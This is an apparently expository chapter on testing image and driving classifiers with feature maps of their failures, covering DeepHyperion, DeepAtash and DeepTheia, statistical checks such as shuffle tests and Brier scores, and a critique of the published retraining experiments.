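Wrong labels cause some correct predictions to be counted as failures. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the map, they make the regions' failure rates look more alike. Suppose the classifier's true failure rates are 2% in one region and 20% in another, and 5% of the labels are wrong in both. If the classifier's answer never matches a wrong label, the measured rates are about 7% and 24%, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 3.5.

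Generated images that no longer show the labelled class can make an uninformative map look informative. If mutated fives turn into legible sixes in one corner of the map, every statistical test will show a high failure rate there, because the false failures really are concentrated in that corner. Only people who look at the images can discover this. They should check the marked cells first, then some unmarked ones, to see whether invalid images are more common in the marked cells.

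### Road shape and driving behaviour

The axes may also have nothing to do with the cause of the failures. In the DeepHyperion study's tests on a simulated car, Zohdinasab and colleagues found no region with a high failure probability when the axes were the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest turn, though the search produced an average of 142.9 failures per run over ten runs. Clear regions appeared when they paired the car's position in its lane with either the variation in its steering or the sharpness of the tightest turn. Those searches averaged 183 and 161.3 failures per run, respectively, so a shortage of failures doesn't explain the difference.

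The sharpness of the tightest turn is an axis on two maps, only one of which has a region. A property can therefore be useful when paired with one axis but not another, so a tester shouldn't discard it after a single map.

Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may characterise failures better than structural ones. This is probably true, but partly because one of the behavioural axes is closely related to the definition of failure. The simulation counts a failure when the car gets too far from the centre of its lane, and this axis measures the car's average distance from that centre. A car that spends the whole drive near the edge of its lane is more likely to cross it. An image map that used the softmax value of the expected class as an axis would have the same problem. It would separate failures from successes very well but explain almost nothing about the images.

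The comparison has two further weaknesses. As with the digit maps, each pair of axes guided its own search, so the maps contain different roads. The marking rule also requires a failure probability above 80%, so the map of road shapes could have no marks even if failure probabilities varied widely across it, for example from 10% to 60%.

### Failures in the emptiest cells

Even good axes can give a poor map if the failures are where there are few images. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) found such failures on MNIST by giving each test image a commonality score, which is low for images unlike the rest. The classifier misclassified 40 of the 356 outliers with low scores, or 11.2%, compared with 0.87% of all test images. These outliers were 3.6% of the images and accounted for nearly half of the errors. The effect was smaller for photographs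 of cats and dogs, with error rates of 20.5% among outliers and 10.5% overall.

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found the same tendency in feature vectors. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the feature vectors of the CIFAR100 training images, then calculated how probable each test image's vector was under it. Misclassified images tended to have less probable vectors (p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹³). A model of the raw pixels hardly separated misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

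A test with thousands of images can detect a small difference, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean the groups are far apart. For one of the two main networks, the mixture detected mistakes about as well as the classifier's calibrated confidence, but for the other it did not. An unusual feature vector is therefore a sign of a possible mistake, but the classifier still labels many images with such vectors correctly.

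Classifiers may make more errors in sparse regions because they have fewer examples to learn from there. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) makes this argument for a simplified classifier that estimates a class's probability from its share of nearby training examples. Where two classes are equally likely, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 neighbours and 25 with four. The boundary between the classes is therefore much less reliable where the data are sparse. Neural networks don't simply count neighbours, so this illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it causes their errors.

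More recent work shows that failures also occur in crowded regions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, rank unlabelled images so that people can label the likely failures first. For each image, their method measures the distance r_c to a nearby training image of class c, choosing the neighbour so that a fixed share η of the class is at least as close. It then estimates the density of that class around the image's feature vector z:

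f(z | c) = η / (V_d · r_c(z)^d)

Here d is the number of dimensions and V_d is a constant that depends on d. An image is atypical if the density of its predicted class is low, and ambiguous if another class is a strong competitor. For instance, an image close to both the fives and the sixes is ambiguous but not atypical, while an image far from the fives and even farther from every other class is atypical but not ambiguous.

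Li and colleagues argue that each measure misses some failures when used alone. They compared their combined method with 23 others on image and text data, including corrupted and manipulated inputs, and it ranked first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the other four. This supports using both measures but doesn't show how any one classifier's failures divide between them.

A map made only from fives shows which fives are atypical, but not where other digits, such as sixes, would fall. The tester can add other digits by running their images through the same extractor and PCA. If many sixes land in a cell full of fives, the failures there may come from images that are ambiguous between the two digits. But the map has only two axes, so the digits may still be far apart in the full feature space.

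When failures fall in sparse cells, the tester can pool those cells to get evidence that single cells can't provide. Suppose 60 cells hold one or two images each, 80 images in total, and the classifier fails on 16 of them. The marking rule needs at least eight images, so it can't mark any of these cells. Together, they have a failure rate of 20%, with a 95% lower bound of about 13%. If the classifier fails on 2% of the other 920 images, the tester has found a real weakness on unusual images, though the map can't divide the failures into kinds.

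### Shuffling the failures

The most direct test compares the map with versions of it in which the outcomes are randomly shuffled among the images. The scan test for failure regions uses the same shuffling, but this test recalculates the ACI of the whole map after each shuffle.

The following invented maps each have four cells, 40 images and eight failures:

| Cell | Images | Failures on map A | Failures on map B |
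|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| ACI | | 0.21 | 0.31 |

There are 76,904,685 ways to distribute eight failures among 40 images, and their average ACI is 0.295. The ACI is 0.21 or lower in 379,980 of them (0.5%), so map A is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is 0.31 or lower in about 95% of them, so map B gives no evidence that the cells matter.

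With hundreds of cells, the tester can use random shuffles instead of counting every arrangement. The tester then calculates the p-value as in the scan test, with a low ACI in place of a high score. If the cells differ in size, the version weighted by images is better. As in the scan test, the shuffles must keep generated variants of one original together.

Shuffling leaves the base failure rate and cell sizes unchanged, so neither can make a map look better than it is. For the weakened digit classifier, a comparison with shuffled maps would show whether an ACI of 0.196 is better or worse than chance. The comparison would also detect the ninefold difference on the map of components 1 and 3, since a shuffled map with cells that large would almost never have an ACI as low as 0.167.

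### Predicting new failures

A small p-value can come from a difference too small to matter, so the tester should also measure how well the map predicts failures on images that weren't used to make it. The tester estimates each cell's failure rate from half of the images and tests those rates on the other half. All variants of an original image must be in the same half. If the tester also uses the classifier's errors to choose the axes or the boundaries, those choices must be made using only the first half.

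The Brier score is a simple measure of the result. It is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so lower is better. Suppose the tester has another 40 images for each of the maps above, again with ten per cell and eight failures in total:

| Map | Predicted rates | New failures per cell | Brier score of the map | Brier score of the base rate |
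|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 10%, 10%, 0% | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| B | 30%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Map A predicts the new failures better than the 20% base rate does. Map B does slightly worse than the base rate, because its cells differ only by chance and those differences don't recur.

In small cells, raw rates make extreme predictions. A cell with one failing image would predict that every later image in it fails. The tester can pull such rates towards the base failure rate q with

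predicted rate = (k + m · q) / (n + m)

where k of the cell's n images failed and m sets the strength of the pull. With m = 5 and a base rate of 5%, the cell with one failure predicts 21% instead of 100%. A cell that was empty in the first half predicts the base rate. The Brier score on held-out images can also guide the choice of grid size, but the tester then needs a third set of images for the final check.

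A map that people will read also needs a human baseline. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson et al., 2023) compared slices from Domino and PlaneSpot with random samples of errors, which a developer can look at without a map. If people describe the classifier's weaknesses just as accurately from random errors, the map hasn't helped them, even if it predicts failures well.

### Repeating the map with other choices

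The last check is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the same region still appears. Stable summary figures aren't enough, because uninformative maps can produce them too. Over ten runs, the weakened classifier's uninformative maps had an ACI of 0.169 ± 0.010 and filled 357.1 ± 5.1 cells.

Cells in maps with different axes have no common coordinates, so the tester should compare the images in the marked regions instead. This requires every map to include the same real images. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, one map has 40 in its marked region, another has 30, and 24 are in both. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about one image, so an overlap of 24 is strong evidence that the maps show the same thing.

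It helps to change one choice at a time, because each change tests for a different problem:

- A new random seed changes the images that the search generates. If the region disappears, it probably depended on a few originals or on a lucky series of mutations.
- A new grid can have wider cells or boundaries shifted by half a cell. If the region disappears, it probably depended on where the old boundaries fell.
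- A new extractor changes the axes. If the region disappears, it may have been a product of the old features, but the new ones may also have missed a real property.

A region that appears with only one extractor deserves a test on fresh images before the tester dismisses it.

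## Retesting a failure region and retraining on it

A developer who finds a failure region will usually want to repair it by retraining, which means continuing the classifier's training with more images of the kind it gets wrong. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest using real images that share the features of a failing cell. But if the region arose by chance, or if the developer has misread what its images have in common, retraining will use the wrong images. A more careful developer works in this order:

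1. Look at the images in the region next to correctly labelled images from neighbouring cells.
2. Write down a hypothesis about the cause, such as "the classifier fails on thin fives that lean left".
3. Collect new images that fit the hypothesis, and others that differ from them in one property.
4. Measure the failure rate on both groups.
5. Retrain only if the new images confirm the weakness.

### Confirming the weakness on new images

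The developer could test the hypothesis about thin, left-leaning fives by asking 50 people to write two fives each with a thin pen, one leaning left and one upright. Suppose the classifier fails on 20 of the leaning digits and 2 of the upright ones. The 95% Wilson intervals for the failure rates are 28% to 54% and 1% to 13%, so the lean clearly matters among thin digits. A third five from each person, leaning left but written with a thick pen, would show whether thinness matters too.

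The new failure rate of 40% may be well below the rate on the map if an illumination search generated the map's images in that region, but it better indicates how often the classifier fails on real handwriting.

If the map has learned axes, the developer can instead run unlabelled images through the feature extractor and label those that fall in the region. This tests the region without relying on a description of it. If the classifier fails on these images but not on images that fit the description, the region is real and the description is wrong. If the classifier does well on both groups, the original failures were probably due to chance or to the way the search altered the images.

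HUDD and SAFE, the tools that cluster failing images, have a similar workflow. According to Attaoui and colleagues, engineers look at a few images from each cluster and identify the cause. They then judge how often that situation occurs and how much harm it could do. For example, a car's seat sensor may misread a child seat with a bag in it, which is common but only causes false alarms. A gaze detector that fails when the driver's face is turned may miss a distracted driver. The engineers could also add another sensor, such as radar, instead of retraining.

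If the engineers retrain, they supply a pool of new images, and the tool selects the ones likely to fail for the same reasons. The engineers label only these images, which saves work, but the network's error rate on them overstates its error rate on the whole pool. Labelling a random sample of the pool as well would give an unbiased estimate of that rate before retraining starts.

The cause also determines which images to collect. For the MNIST-Sum model that misread some 3s as 2s, Konforti and colleagues recommend adding training images that help it tell the two digits apart. In a CelebA slice, the model recognised each property correctly but had rarely seen the combination. Blonde men without big noses made up about 1.5% of the samples, compared with about 22% for the corresponding group of women. The remedy there is to collect more images of that combination. Konforti and colleagues leave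 retraining their models to future work.

### Generating failures in a chosen cell

Some kinds of image are hard to collect. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) presents a tool that generates failures in one chosen cell instead of across the whole map. The tool is meant for classifiers whose users send them kinds of image that were rare during development.

DeepAtash measures how many cells separate an image from the target:

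d = Σ_i ⌈g_i / s_i⌉

Here s_i is the width of the target cell on axis i, and g_i is the gap between the image's value and the cell's nearest edge, or zero if the value lies within the cell's range. Each fraction g_i/s_i is rounded up. If the target cell covers boldness from 40 to 50 and rotation from −80 to −60, a digit with boldness 63 and rotation −45 has a distance of ⌈13/10⌉ + ⌈15/20⌉ = 3.

The search alters digits by moving points on their outlines, as DeepHyperion does. It favors images that are close to the target cell, close to being misclassified, and very different from the images already found. One image ranks above another if it is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. The program archives images that fall in the target cell or an adjacent one and, at the end, discards those that the classifier labels correctly. Of the six versions the researchers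 tried, the best overall used all three criteria at once and measured differences between images in an autoencoder's latent space.

They tested the tool on human-defined axes with three kinds of target. Dark cells met the marking rule for a high misbehaviour probability, grey cells had a probability of 0.8 or less, and white cells were empty. The table gives the average number of failing fives in the target cell after a one-hour run:

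| Target | Axes | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Discontinuity and boldness | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| Dark | Discontinuity and rotation | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Dark | Rotation and boldness | 15.6 | 2.7 |
| Grey | Discontinuity and boldness | 28.4 | 3.7 |
| Grey | Discontinuity and rotation | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Grey | Rotation and boldness | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| White | Discontinuity and boldness | 10.4 | 0 |
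| White | Discontinuity and rotation | 1.7 | 0 |
| White | Rotation and boldness | 28.0 | 0 |

DeepAtash found about 12 times as many failures as DeepHyperion on average, and the ratio was similar for film reviews. Zohdinasab and colleagues state that DeepAtash did better for every target, but it did worse in the second row. They chose the targets from cells in DeepHyperion's maps that it had left empty or filled less than average. This suits the intended use, but it guaranteed that DeepHyperion would do poorly.

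DeepAtash can't confirm a failure region, because it keeps only failures. It found some even in the grey cells, where the classifier does better.

DeepAtash can supply training data. The researchers retrained the digit classifier on the original training set plus half of the generated failures. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to between 99.02% and 99.92%, depending on the axes. For film reviews, accuracy rose to between 97.35% and 99.47%.

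Accuracy on the original test sets rose too, from 99.11% to about 99.23% for digits and from 88.19% to about 89.57% for reviews. The researchers suggest that training on rare combinations of features helped the classifiers generalise. But the searches had started from images and reviews in those test sets, so the retraining data included altered copies of some test items.

For digits, such copies are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The classifier got about 12 more digits right after retraining, but it had probably misread only about ten of the test set's fives before retraining. The six extra passes through the training data may have helped by themselves. Retraining for six passes without the generated digits would have shown how much.

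*Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) later extended the tool to simulated driving. Simulations are slow, so the new version uses a fast model to predict their outcomes. It produced up to 60 times as many failures with the desired features as the baseline, and retraining on them improved the driving system.

### DeepTheia's retraining experiment

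Zohdinasab and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DeepTheia. They randomly split the failing images from each run in half, one half for retraining and the other held back for testing. For digits, they added the retraining half to the full training set and trained for six more passes.

ImageNet's training set was too large for this. For each generated pizza, they instead added one real photograph from each of the other 999 classes, then trained ResNet50 for 15 passes. They did this only for pizzas. The values after retraining are averages with their spreads:

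| Classifier and extractor | Original test set, before | Original test set, after | Held-back failures, before | Held-back failures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, own features | 99.25% | 99.27% ± 0.05 | 0% | 99.59% ± 0.67 |
| Digits, VGG16 | 99.25% | 99.27% ± 0.06 | 0% | 99.96% ± 0.14 |
| ResNet50, own features | 79.17% | 76.73% ± 0.03 | 0% | 51.16% ± 16.80 |
| ResNet50, VGG16 | 79.22% | 76.58% ± 0.02 | 0% | 63.33% ± 28.18 |

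The starting accuracy is 0% because the researchers kept only failures. Many of these images may lie just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, and almost any further training moves that boundary slightly, correcting some of them. Part of the gain might therefore have appeared without any generated images in the training set, but the researchers do not report results from further training without those images.

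The held-back images may also be near copies of the training images, because the random split ignores which original each one came from. If an original has nine failing variants and one is held back, the chance that none of the other eight is in the training half is only about 1 in 256. An accuracy of 99.96% could then mean that the classifier has learned to handle particular digits rather than a kind of handwriting.

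Another possible shortcut is the look of generated images. In the ImageNet training set, only the pizza class contained generated images, so ResNet50 could have learned to classify any image with the generator's typical textures as pizza. Testing on the original test set can't rule this out because that set contains no generated images. A researcher could check by generating teddies with the same software and counting how many the retrained network classifies as pizza. The digit classifier could have learned a similar shortcut, since only the fives had been converted to vector drawings and back.

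Accuracy on the held-back pizzas varied too much between runs to rank the two extractors. The article doesn't give the number of held-back pizzas, but if the images were independent, chance alone would produce a spread of 16.8 points with about nine images and 28.2 points with about three. With so few images, a single one could account for the 12-point difference between the extractors.

### What retraining cost on the original test set

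ResNet50's accuracy on the original test set fell by about 2.5 percentage points, which Zohdinasab and colleagues describe as "no significant drop". Repetitions differed by at most 0.03 points, so the drop is far too large to be random variation in the retraining. It amounts to about 1,000 more errors on 40,000 test photographs, which a developer would be unlikely to accept in exchange for correcting a few unusual pizza images.

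The drop in accuracy on the original test set probably came from making 15 passes over a training set with only a few images per class, not from the generated failures. As a baseline, the researchers also retrained ResNet50 with 10 images that Stable Diffusion had made from simple prompts such as "A photo of pizza", without a map or a search. Accuracy fell almost as much as it had with the generated failures, from 79.19% to 76.68%. The digit classifier, which kept its full training set, showed no such loss. Fewer passes or more of the original photographs might prevent the drop.

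The baseline's other result is hard to interpret. The article reports an accuracy of 0.58% ± 0.16 on the held-back baseline images before retraining and 0.66% ± 0.21 afterwards. The researchers attribute the small improvement to simple prompts producing typical, easily classified images, but ResNet50 should not have got more than 99% of such images wrong.

The figures are probably fractions with a misplaced percent sign. Each test used five images, half of 10, so it could only score 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. To average 0.58%, ResNet50 would have had to label only one image correctly in about 34 tests, and the standard deviation would have been over 3 points, not 0.16. An accuracy of 58% with a standard deviation of 16 points is much more plausible. Retraining then raised it to 66%. Even 58% is low for easily classified images, given that ResNet50 gets about 80% of real photographs right.

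On either reading, the baseline doesn't show that DeepTheia's images are better for retraining. The researchers tested each retrained network on images from the same source as its retraining images, and only DeepTheia's test images were selected because ResNet50 failed on them. A direct comparison would test both networks on the same images.

### A stronger experiment

A stronger experiment would keep all variants of one original in the same half and test the retrained classifier on newly collected photographs. These should include photographs that land in the failure region and others of the same class that land elsewhere. The researcher would also train several versions of the classifier for the same number of passes, with the same number of added images:

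| Images added for retraining | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| More of the original training images | Measures the effect of further training |
| New photographs of the class, chosen at random | Measures the effect of more examples |
| Misclassified photographs, chosen without a map | Measures the effect of training on failures |
| Misclassified photographs from the failure region | Measures what the map adds |

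If the last two versions do equally well on new photographs from the region, the map hasn't improved the training data, but it could still have reduced the labeling needed to collect it. To find 100 failures, a developer has to label about 250 photographs in a region with a 40% failure rate, compared with about 2,000 at a base failure rate of 5%.

The researcher should also check accuracy on each class separately, because a classifier retrained on unusual pizzas may start to label other dishes as pizza. In a test set of 50,000 photographs with 50 per class, mislabeling ten more potpies lowers overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, but it lowers accuracy on potpies by 20 percentage points.
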